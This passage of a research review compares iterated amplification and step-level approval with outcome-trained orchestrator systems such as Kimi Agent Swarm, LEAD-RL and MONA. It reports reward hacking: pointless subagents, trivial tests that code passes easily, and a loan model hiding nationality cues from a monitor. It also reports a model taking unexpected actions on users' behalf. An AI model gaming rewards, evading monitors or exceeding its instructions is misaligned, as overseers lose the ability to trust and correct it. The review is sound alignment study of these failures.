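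Wentworth argued that a single subproblem that people can't split properly is enough to spoil the result. He didn't deny that some tasks split well, as assembly lines show, but a tree for a very hard task has to split a great many subproblems. If a task contains 100 subproblems and each has an independent 99% chance of splitting well, all of them do so only about 37% of the time. This overstates the problem if a failed split is easy to notice and redo, but the film reviews suggest that often nobody notices the missing piece.

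He also described how a large tree could mislead the person at the top even if every helper is honest. One helper ignores its question and instead argues persuasively that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The helper above is convinced and passes the message on. An enormous tree will produce many such messages, and the ones helpers most readily pass on will reach the top, whether or not they are true. This illustrates the worry that a team might end up selecting for answers its members are willing to accept.

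Rohin Shah answered that a tree of copies not only lacks an office's politics but can also be far larger. A hundred rounds of training, with two subquestions at each step, approximate a team of about 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no human organisation has been able to try. The relay's failure didn't change his mind, because he had predicted before it began that ten-minute turns would make a hard problem take more than fifty times as long. As he remembered it, Ought had deliberately picked very hard cases.

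I think Shah's best point is that copies of a model can learn to work together more easily than employees can. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, so elaborate ones quickly become too expensive. Copies of a model share the same weights, so once the model has learned a detailed procedure for writing subtasks, flagging missing context and sending questions back, every copy can use it. Wentworth accepted this, but said that such procedures should then be at the centre of the proposals, and that researchers should be testing them on people. He was less convinced that size helps, since organisations seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that a huge team helps only if each larger team does at least slightly better than a smaller one.

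Relying on better procedures requires someone to find them, and the obvious way is to try several and keep whichever gives the best final answers. Ought's developers did this by hand for their questions about placebos. A person who reads and approves each revision can keep every step meaningful. Letting reinforcement learn­ing make the revisions takes much less effort, and it can try far more of them if final answers are easy to check.

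### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers could avoid deciding how to split a task, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. Nobody has to write down the intermediate steps or judge them.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed how far training on outcomes could go. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, and the more polished R1. R1-Zero learned to reason without human demonstrations of reasoning, according to a later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Simple rules rewarded it for a correct final answer and for laying out its reasoning in the right format.

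The training algorithm, GRPO, gets a useful signal from these crude marks by comparing attempts. The model tries the same problem several times. If attempt *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its score is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes everything in the correct attempts more likely, including any mistakes the model recovered from, and everything in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

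DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which are networks that learn to score each step in a chain of reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why DeepSeek abandoned the idea early in R1's development. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. The company wrote that using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and fixing the judge required another training process. DeepSeek also avoided learned judges of final answers because it found that they too could be exploited in large-scale training.

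Ought and DeepSeek cited the same danger but drew opposite conclusions. Ought feared that a system trained on outcomes would learn to exploit the measure of success. DeepSeek found that a learned judge of the steps was easier to exploit than a fixed rule for checking a sum. Both can be right, because a check that an answer equals 42 is hard to exploit, while a measure of whether a treatment helped people is not. Only questions of the first kind were available in quantity for training.

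DeepSeek's account is also weaker evidence against the original design than it may appear, because it reports a failed attempt during development without a controlled comparison. A process reward model is a crude substitute for an overseer, and has the weakness that Wei Dai saw in any flawed rater. A team of copies that improves along with the model might do better, but someone would have to keep updating it, and DeepSeek counted that kind of extra work against process rewards. The difficulty of defining a step is a more direct problem for iterated amplification, which requires dividing tasks into pieces that someone can assess.

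*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests another reason to prefer outcomes. R1 learned during training to notice and correct its own mistakes partway through a problem, and the guide claims this wouldn't have happened if a judge had scored every step. That is plausible if the judge marks down every wrong turn. But a better judge might approve of trying an idea, finding the flaw and going back, so the claim is a stronger argument against crude step scores than against approval in general.

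### The return of the judge

DeepSeek trained R1 on more than checkable answers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek started R1 on a few thousand examples written in a more conversational style and added a reward for keeping to one language. This was a very simple reward for how the work was done. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that it slightly reduced performance, and that DeepSeek kept it because people found the result more readable.

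A later stage of reinforcement learning, meant to make R1 more helpful and less harmful, covered all kinds of requests, most of which have no answer key. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, DeepSeek therefore brought back reward models trained on preferences, after earlier stages had established the model's reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* likewise says that step-by-step judges are unnecessary in mathematics and code because answers can be checked, but that a score for the outcome may not be enough for subjective work such as creative writing.

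This brings back part of what Christiano wanted, because a reward model that rates R1's reply to a question about iron tablets evaluates the work itself. But the reward model usually rates a finished answer, so applying that rating to every step of a long delegation tree would make it an outcome reward again.

### An attractor that pulled harder than expected

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun predicted that outcome training would be an "attractor", a state that systems tend to slide into. A developer splits a task sensibly, tracks one overall measure, and finds that adjusting all the parts together improves it. They thought this kind of adjustment could almost always improve the measure, but that the parts would then no longer match their labels. They expected strong pressure to train most digital systems this way, and less pressure as process-based systems got better.

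They thought process supervision might be an attractor too. A well-designed system could inspect every proposed change to itself and reject any that improved the results but left some part without a clear role. They admitted this attractor was weaker. It would protect only systems that already used process supervision, and they were assuming a fairly sharp line between parts with a clear role and parts without one.

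At the time, they judged that process-based systems were ahead, because most software contained little machine learning and used it for small, understandable jobs. But they also noted that end-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. They wrote that OpenAI and DeepMind had better tools for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers tended to prefer training on outcomes even where it worked less well. Impressive results from process-based feedback might change that preference.

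In reasoning, the impressive result came from training on outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun's prediction about direction held up within three years, but they had described developers gradually eroding a meaningful structure that people had designed. R1-Zero had no such structure. DeepSeek gave it problems and a way to check the answers, and the model worked out its own steps. Those steps were in words, which makes them easier to inspect than MuZero's internal states, although keeping them readable slightly reduced performance.

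R1 also fits their expectation that most systems would end up between the extremes, since it was trained with written examples, rule-based checks and learned preferences. But they had hoped for systems based largely on process, with small amounts of outcome training. They also thought that if early advanced systems caused trouble, developers would probably switch to process supervision for the most important uses, provided it worked well enough by then. That would require solving the problems that made DeepSeek give up process supervision, which were defining a step and judging it reliably at a cost developers will pay.

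## How are today's orchestrators trained, and where do they depart from the original design?

DeepSeek rewarded a model for the final answer its reasoning reached. A year later, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, used outcome reward to teach a model to delegate. Its Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, 2026, has a mode called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator splits a task, creates subagents and runs them in parallel. This delegation tree is much like Christiano's, but Moonshot trains it very differently.

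Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* traces the idea to June 2025, when an employee wanted Kimi to collect stock market information every day. She had reached the hundredth line of if-else code when she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand, and wondered why the model couldn't make these choices itself. Christiano and colleagues would have considered those hundred lines the useful part, because they record how a person splits the task.

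### A trainable orchestrator with frozen subagents

The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. One training episode goes roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator receives a task that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limit on steps. Some tasks require many independent searches, others several lines of reasoning that come together late. There are also long documents to analyse and large batches of files to download. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel.
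2. At each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or creates a group of subagents and gives each one a subtask.
3. The subagents work separately, each with its own memory, and send back their results without the full record of how they got them.
4. The orchestrator carries on until it has a final answer. The answer gets a score, and reinforcement learning updates the orchestrator only.

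The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. Training treats their reports as observations, just like a web page the orchestrator opened. The Kimi Team started with small subagents to save computation and later moved to larger ones.

The team froze the subagents to avoid a credit assignment problem. In its words, "a correct final answer does not guarantee flawless subagent execution", and a wrong answer doesn't mean that every subagent failed. In the iron tree, one helper may misread a trial while the other twenty-nine get theirs right and the recommendation is still right. Training every helper on the final score would then reinforce the misreading. Freezing also keeps training stable, because the orchestrator doesn't have to adjust to helpers that keep changing.

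This is close to Ought's worry that a step trained on the final result will stop doing the task it is labeled as doing, although the Kimi Team treats it as an engineering problem and doesn't discuss safety. A frozen helper can't learn to call a sloppy trial "low risk of bias" to help the answer pass, but the orchestrator can still learn to ask it a different question.

Agent Swarm uses trial and error to train the model that splits the task, and it leaves the helpers unchanged. Iterated amplification instead trains the helpers, and a model splits tasks only by copying a person.

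### A reward with two temporary terms

For a task *x* and a solution *y*, the PARL reward is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ₁ · *r*_parallel + λ₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf(*x*, *y*).

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the second depends on how many of their subtasks they finish. The last term, *r*_perf, measures how well the whole task went. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only task success counts.

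When a task has a verifiable answer, K2.5's reinforcement learning checks it with a fixed rule. For open-ended work, it uses generative reward models, which grade a response on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and level of detail. The Kimi Team also applies these graders to coding and search agents, and varies the grading criteria to make the graders harder to exploit. The graders are the nearest thing to an overseer in K2.5's training. But *r*_perf evaluates the solution as a whole, and no term in the PARL reward measures whether a particular subtask was worth delegating.

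The learning algorithm resembles the one DeepSeek used. It compares several attempts at the same task, then applies each attempt's score to everything the orchestrator wrote, including its messages to subagents. If an attempt succeeds, training therefore reinforces a biased request for favorable trials as much as it would an honest request.

### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

The Kimi Team added the two temporary terms to address two ways training can go wrong. One is serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. Early in training, the orchestrator writes poor subtasks and combines the reports badly, so it may do better alone. Rewarding only success then discourages delegation before the orchestrator has practiced enough to benefit from it. The instantiation term, *r*_parallel, counters this by rewarding the orchestrator for delegating.

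Rewarding the orchestrator for having subagents causes the opposite problem, spurious parallelism, in which it creates many subagents without meaningfully splitting the task. The Kimi Team classes this as reward hacking.

The bonus can reverse the ranking of two strategies, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose λ₁ is 0.2, any attempt that uses subagents earns the full bonus, and there is no completion term yet. An orchestrator that works alone succeeds 60% of the time and scores 0.60 on average. One that creates pointless subagents succeeds only 55% of the time, because their reports distract it, but it scores 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75, so training favours it. At λ₁ = 0, the scores are 0.60 and 0.55, and training favours working alone.

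The ranking changes at λ₁ = 0.05. If the weight falls steadily from 0.2 to zero, training favours the pointless swarm for the first three-quarters of the schedule. The bonus also fails to separate this swarm from an early-stage orchestrator that makes a real attempt to split the task, since both succeed 55% of the time and score 0.75.

The completion term is supposed to separate them. Suppose it has a weight of 0.1 and increases with the share of subtasks that finish.

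| What the orchestrator does | Task success | Subtasks finished | Average score early in training | Average score once both weights are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60% | None assigned | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hands out subtasks that nobody can finish | 55% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Hands out trivial subtasks | 55% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Splits the task well | 65% | 70% | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Without the completion term, splitting a task well would score 0.10 higher than creating a swarm of either impossible or trivial subtasks. With the term, the lead over impossible subtasks grows to 0.17, but the lead over trivial ones shrinks to 0.07. The term measures whether subtasks finish, and "find the title of this paper" finishes more reliably than "work out whether this trial's dropouts bias the result". An orchestrator can therefore raise its completion rate by asking easier questions, whether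 or not the answers are useful.

Reducing the weights to zero is probably the most important safeguard in the design because it removes the incentive to create pointless subagents, but the habit may remain. If the orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time with or without them, the final reward is the same either way, so training doesn't discourage their use.

### Counting only the slowest subagent

Agent Swarm also has a limit on how long an episode may run. The limit counts critical steps, which approximate how long the user has to wait:

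CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( *S*_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ *S*_sub,ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ ).

Here *S*_main⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t*, usually one, and *S*_sub,ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number the *i*th subagent takes in that stage. Because the subagents run in parallel, only the slowest one's steps count.

Suppose the orchestrator spends one step sending three subagents to read trials, and they take 12, 5 and 5 steps. The stage counts as 1 + 12 = 13 steps. If the orchestrator splits the same 22 steps of reading more evenly, as 8, 7 and 7, the stage counts as 9. The limit therefore encourages a balanced split, which leaves more room for further work.

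Counting critical steps doesn't penalize extra subagents, though. Twenty more that take eight steps each and find nothing useful would leave the count at 9. They would even raise the usual measure of speedup, total steps divided by critical steps, from about 2.6 (23/9) to about 20 (183/9), although the answer would arrive no sooner. Wu, Liu and colleagues warn about this in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), where they use the speedup measure and report accuracy and total computation beside it.

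*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, offers some evidence that running more subagents at once doesn't always save more time. K2.5 had the highest average number of subagents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The cause could be subagents waiting for each other or repeating each other's work, so the result doesn't show that K2.5 creates meaningless subtasks.

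### What Agent Swarm gained

On WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting large sets of facts, Agent Swarm raised K2.5's item-level F1 from 72.8% to 79.0%. F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of wanted items that were found. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose. Between target F1 scores of 30% and 70%, the single agent's running time increased from about 1.8 to over 7 times a fixed baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that baseline.

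The gains on two other tests were larger. Accuracy on BrowseComp, whose questions take a lot of searching to answer, rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. The score on the company's own swarm benchmark rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, but its designers chose tasks that suit parallel work.

Some of the BrowseComp gain seems to come from saving context space. A single agent fills its context with search results and eventually runs out of room, while an orchestrator sees only its subagents' reports. The Kimi Team also tested a single agent that discards its history when it runs out of room, and it scored 74.9%. The swarm leads this agent by 3.5 points, compared with 17.8 over the ordinary single agent. The swarm is also faster, but Moonshot AI tells users that a swarm task costs several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

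These comparisons are between a swarm and a single agent, not between a trained and an untrained orchestrator, so they don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning on delegation. The best sign that training mattered is that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training.

Wu and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on BrowseComp with a smaller model, Ling-3-Flash. Before they trained it to delegate, its accuracy was 59.0% without subagents and 58.0% with them. After training, subagents raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. But subagents also raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they didn't train to delegate, from 67.4% to 75.3%. Apparently a strong general model can benefit from delegation without special training, though a weaker one may need it.

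### Scoring the plan's form

The PARL reward provides little information about which of an orchestrator's decisions affected the outcome. E3-Orch, a system from Monash University, is designed to fix this while keeping the subagents frozen. In each cycle, its orchestrator proposes a milestone, such as "establish which trials are usable", then writes a plan that divides the milestone into subtasks, lists their dependencies, and assigns each to a subagent. When the results come back, the orchestrator sets the next milestone or gives its answer.

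During training, *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) returns to a decision in the middle of an attempt, keeps everything before it, and tries something else from there. In the iron tree, two branches might start from the same thirty trials, with one plan checking every trial in full and the other reading only the abstracts. Because the branches share a history, comparing their final answers gives better evidence about the plans than comparing two unrelated attempts would.

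Each milestone or plan then gets three scores. The performance score depends on how many of the attempts that continued from it ended in a correct answer. If *k* out of *n* did, the score is

1 − B(*k* + 1, 2*n* − *k* + 2) / B(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1),

where B is the beta function. This is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed *n* times out of *n*, if any success rate was equally likely beforehand. A decision with no successes scores 0.5. One success in one attempt gives about 0.83 and four in four gives about 0.996, so a decision needs repeated success to get close to full marks.

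The cost score compares a decision's cost with the average cost of the alternatives tried at the same point. The completeness score is 1 if the plan contains all the required fields, has valid, non-circular dependencies, names an existing subagent for every subtask, and runs and produces a result. Otherwise, it is 0.

None of these conditions tests whether the split makes sense, so the misguided plan from the iron tree, in which helpers collect as many reports of reduced fatigue as they can, would get full marks for completeness. The completeness score checks more than K2.5's completion term does, but it still checks only form. E3-Orch also prompts its orchestrator to choose milestones that someone could verify independently, which would make them suitable for an overseer to rate, but Liu and colleagues score them by the final answers instead.

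They report that E3-Orch beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks, in mathematics, simulated physical tasks and online research.

### Imitating a teacher first

Another way to avoid serial collapse is to start with a model that already delegates. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this by imitation, training a small model on 61,201 attempts by a strong teacher model that split up tasks from 38 public datasets. It then trains the small model with reinforcement learning on 2,976 harder questions that neither the teacher nor an early version of the system had answered correctly.

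In the imitation stage, as in amplification, the model learns by imitating a team, but this team isn't a person helped by copies of that model. Outcomes also affect training before reinforcement learning begins, because Cui and colleagues kept only demonstrations whose final answers passed a check. When the teacher split a task badly but still reached the correct answer, the student learned the bad split.

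For the second stage, let *b* be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let *c* be the cost of the attempt on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is

*R* = *b* [(1 − α) + α(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *b*) *S*,

with α set to 0.1. The term *S* rewards plans in a valid format and can't exceed 0.10. A correct answer therefore earns between 0.9 and 1, and a wrong one at most 0.1, however tidy the plan. This prevents the kind of reversal in the invented K2.5 example, where a bonus for the form of the work outweighed a difference in success. Training gives each of the orchestrator's turns a share of the final reward, discounted for earlier turns, plus a small score of its own for things like a valid format or a repair.

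The orchestrator here is a model with seven billion parameters, much weaker than the frozen subagents it directs, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Cui and colleagues report an average accuracy of 77.0% on 13 benchmarks, about 16% above the best hand-designed workflow they tested, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question. The orchestrator saves money partly by answering simple questions itself or with one call to a cheap model.

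AOrchestra stays closer to pure imitation. Its orchestrator can only delegate or finish, and it defines each subagent by an instruction, context, tools and a model. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (*AORCHESTRA*, 2026) trained the orchestrator to copy expert delegations, which raised its accuracy on GAIA, a test of general assistants, by 11.51 points. They did not use reinforcement learning, though they note that others could add it.

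Outcomes still shaped another version of the system, in which a second model read records of past attempts, including their success and cost, and rewrote the orchestrator's instructions. Accuracy rose by 3.03 points and the average cost fell by 18.5%. Ought's developers had done much the same thing by hand when they revised how they split questions about placebos. The second model's revisions are in plain language, so a person could read and reject them, but success and cost still guide the search for them.

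### Training the subagents too

Frozen subagents can't improve at their tasks. Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained both roles together in a system called LEAD-RL. One model acts as both the orchestrator and the subagents, with different instructions for each role, and a single update trains it on everything it did in both roles.

They had to deal with the credit problem that the Kimi Team had avoided, so they used a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge individual reports. They gave the judge the original question, the correct answer, the subtask, the subagent's report and the evidence the subagent found, but not the team's final answer. The judge labeled each report helpful, neutral or harmful, and any helpful or harmful label with less than 0.8 confidence became neutral.

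The label doesn't earn a reward. It decides whether the subagent inherits the team's credit. Suppose the team attempts a question four times and gets it right twice. By the same kind of group comparison that DeepSeek used, each successful attempt is worth +1 and each failed one −1. Before an adjustment for the number of subagents, the credit works out like this:

| Team's final answer | Label on the report | Credit to the subagent | Credit to the orchestrator |
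|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Helpful or neutral | +1 | +1 |
| Right | Harmful | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong | Helpful | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Neutral or harmful | −1 | −1 |

This kind of judge can only withhold credit. A subagent that does excellent work gets none if its team fails, whereas an approving overseer would have rated the work highly. The judge also never rates the orchestrator, whose reward is always the team's result.

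Wu and colleagues compared four versions on BrowseComp. The three that used reinforcement learning all started from the version trained by imitation.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Outcome reward for the orchestrator, subagents frozen | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
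| Outcome reward shared by everyone | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Sharing the outcome reward made the subagents' reports worse. The proportion of helpful reports fell by six points, and the proportion of harmful ones rose by about one. This fits Ought's argument that training a step on the final result need not make it better at its own job. Both ordinary kinds of outcome training also produced slightly lower accuracy than imitation alone, and LEAD-RL's accuracy was only a point higher, though differences this small could be partly due to chance.

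The figures for LEAD-RL's own reports warrant some caution because they use the same type of label that guided its training, but this doesn't affect the comparison between imitation and shared reward. The result for frozen subagents doesn't show that K2.5's design fails, since Wu and colleagues used a different model and didn't include K2.5's two temporary rewards. They suggest that a mismatch can arise if developers train an orchestrator with old, frozen subagents and then use the updated model in both roles.

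LEAD-RL's judge has access to the correct answer, which Christiano's overseer was never supposed to need. This makes it better informed than most judges, but only on questions that somebody has already answered.

### What the large laboratories have disclosed

Moonshot AI has kept expanding Agent Swarm. The company says K2.6, released in April 2026, can run up to 300 subagents and make over 4,000 tool calls in a task, while the orchestrator handles about 15 steps. Kimi's product page, *Agent Swarm*, now offers a K3 version and still describes the system as trained with PARL.

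Kimi (2026) launched K3 in July with an example in which more than twenty subagents helped analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. In the launch post, the company warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear instruction, and attributes this to training that emphasises long, difficult tasks. The warning is about the model in general, but it is relevant to orchestrators because they have to interpret unclear instructions all the time.

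Much less is public about its American competitors. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed research papers and company documents up to May 4, 2026, and found Kimi to be the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex app manages several programming agents at once. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users define subagents, and Anthropic has described sixteen copies of Claude building a C compiler together. Neither company said in its public material whether it used reinforcement learning to train this coordination, though both may well do so.

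By late September, Liu and colleagues had listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra among the advanced systems that use orchestration, but they wrote that existing orchestrators still rely largely on hand-written logic and prompts. A product with subagents therefore does not necessarily have an outcome-trained orchestrator.

Zhang also recorded which part of a system each training method gives credit to. Of the 84 works in the non-exhaustive collection, 23 assign a signal to whole agents and only two to individual messages. Only one of those two estimates how the outcome would have differed with another message. In an approval-based delegation tree, messages would be among the most important things for the overseer to rate, but researchers have rarely trained on them separately so far.

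### Departures from iterated amplification

The table compares the systems with the original design. Its last column covers distillation, which none of the newer systems uses to replace the tree. They still run the tree after training, and each user question can start a new round of delegation.

| System | Who decides how to split the task? | What is scored? | How far does credit reach? | Does a better-informed overseer judge each delegation? | Is the tree deployed? |
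|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person, or a model that copies the person | Similarity to the team's work, or the team's rating | Only the work copied or rated | Yes: the overseer demonstrates the delegation or can rate it with help from copies | No, a single model learns to answer alone |
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator, by trial and error | Task success, plus subagents created and subtasks finished early in training | Everything the orchestrator wrote, but not the subagents' work | No | Yes |
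| E3-Orch | The orchestrator, by trial and error within a fixed cycle | Correct final answers, cost, and well-formed plans | Back from the final answer to each milestone and plan | No, a program checks only the plan's form | Yes |
| Uno-Orchestra | A teacher model first, then the orchestrator by trial and error | Similarity to successful demonstrations, then correct answers and cost | Every turn the orchestrator took | No | Yes |
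| AOrchestra | An orchestrator that copies experts or follows instructions revised by another model | Similarity to expert delegations, or success and cost | The copied delegation, or the instructions as a whole | No | Yes |
| LEAD-RL | The orchestrator, through imitation and then trial and error | Correct final answers | All of the orchestrator's work, and the subagents' unless a label blocks it | No, but a judge that knows the answer labels each report | Yes |

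## What happens when approval replaces outcome reward in practice?

None of the newer systems in that table lets a better-informed overseer rate each delegation, so we can't tell from their results what such ratings would change. Smaller experiments offer some evidence. Researchers first compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in school mathematics, where a person can mark each line of a solution and a program can mark the answer. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind tested something closer to Christiano's proposal on tasks where a model could get more reward by cheating over several steps.

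### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school math word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found a wrong step in the model's reasoning.

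Some versions imitated solutions written by people. Others were given only five worked examples and then learned from whichever of their own solutions reached the right answer. Every version wrote 96 solutions per problem and picked one, either by majority vote or with a learned judge. The judge was either an answer judge, which predicts whether the final answer will be right, or a step judge, which predicts whether the steps so far are correct.

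| Training | How the model picked a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Learn from own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitate people | Answer judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Learn from own right answers | Answer judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitate people, then learn from own right answers | Answer judge | 14.2% | 3.7% |
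| Imitate people, then learn from step ratings | Step judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on answers alone gave nearly as many right answers as imitation, but the solutions contained many more faulty steps. One solution, about how many face masks a man uses, included the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total. Outcome reward can't penalize such an error when the final answer is right.

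However, the model in the fifth row, which imitated people first and was trained on answers afterwards, made about as few step errors as the model trained on step ratings. So the starting point seems to matter a lot, as well as what training rewards. The trace error rates are also noisy. The 3.8% in the last row falls to 0.5% if both annotators must agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 7.1% if one is enough.

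The model in the last row followed a rule much like Christiano's. It wrote 96 versions of the next step, kept the one the step judge rated highest, and continued from there, so no step got credit for a later one. This did not lower its accuracy. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a wrong step usually ruins the answer. The answer judge was trained without step labels, yet its ratings matched people's step labels 85% of the time and the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not carry over to other work, where, for instance, manipulating users can raise the satisfaction they report.

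In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more feedback, with about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Their step judge picked a correct solution for 78.2% of held-out competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an answer judge. The two judges learned from different data, but the step judge also did better when the researchers trained smaller judges of both kinds on identical solutions.

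They called this a negative alignment tax, meaning the safer method also performed better. However, they tested only the judges and never trained a model to satisfy them. Their labellers also knew the correct final answers, which an overseer of a very hard task would not know.

Later work makes the result look less general. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step judges often fail on problems harder than the usual benchmarks, and do worse than language models that critique a solution line by line. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a step judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors. DeepSeek had made the same complaint.

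Labels are expensive too, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that does without them. The method rewards a judge only for predicting the final result correctly, and the paper reports that the judge gets better at checking steps as a by-product. That makes sense where bad steps lead to bad results, but where cheating works, the same training could teach the judge to approve of it.

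Steps are also harder to judge outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an agent took the right action, so developers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Such an estimate can reward an early step for setting up a later hack, even though it looks like feedback on the step alone.

### How MONA cuts off later rewards

David Lindner, who worked on the DeepMind experiments, told Filan that they began as a study of process supervision. By then, he said, people training reasoning models typically used the term to mean rewarding each step while still maximising the sum of the rewards. His team wanted to reward each step without maximising the sum, and called their method MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

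In situation *sᵢ*, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*sᵢ*, *a*) + E[ Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᵀ γʲ⁻ⁱ *r*(*sⱼ*, *aⱼ*) ],

which is the immediate reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps up to the last step *T*, discounted by γ. MONA looks for the action that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*sᵢ*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*sᵢ*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later. In their language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues implemented this by cutting each recorded attempt into one-step episodes and running an ordinary learning algorithm on them.

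A model trained this way can still do better than its overseer. Suppose an expert habitually takes an action that leads to 7 points, but would earn 8 by taking another action and then continuing as usual. A perfect imitator earns 7. If the approval accurately reflects what the expert would earn after each action, MONA picks the second action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this kind of approval, MONA earns at least as much as the expert. The proof covers only measured reward and assumes accurate approval and perfect training.

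### Trivial tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments, each with a hack that needs at least two steps. They gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards, so the only difference was how far back each method assigned credit for those rewards.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The hack was to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. For example, if every test expects zero, a program that always returns zero passes them all.

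The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned this hack. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on those tests.

The ratings for tests counted for a tenth as much as the code's score. In an invented case that shows why the methods diverged, thorough tests get a rating of 0.90 and the code passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.85 and the code passes them all.

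| Tests | Credit under ordinary reinforcement learning | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.085 + 1.00 = 1.085 | 0.085 |

MONA favours the thorough tests here only because the rater scores them slightly higher. Filan pointed out that trivial tests would score just as well if the rater judged only correctness. Lindner agreed that MONA would then favour neither kind of test, and the outcome would depend on the model's existing tendencies. He thought their rater also gave comprehensive tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. This was partly intentional, he said, because the rater stood in for a person with imperfect judgement. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

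The second environment is the most like a delegation tree. A model summarised a loan application, then decided whether to lend after seeing only its own summary. A monitor penalised the summary for any hint of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality did so every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

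0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

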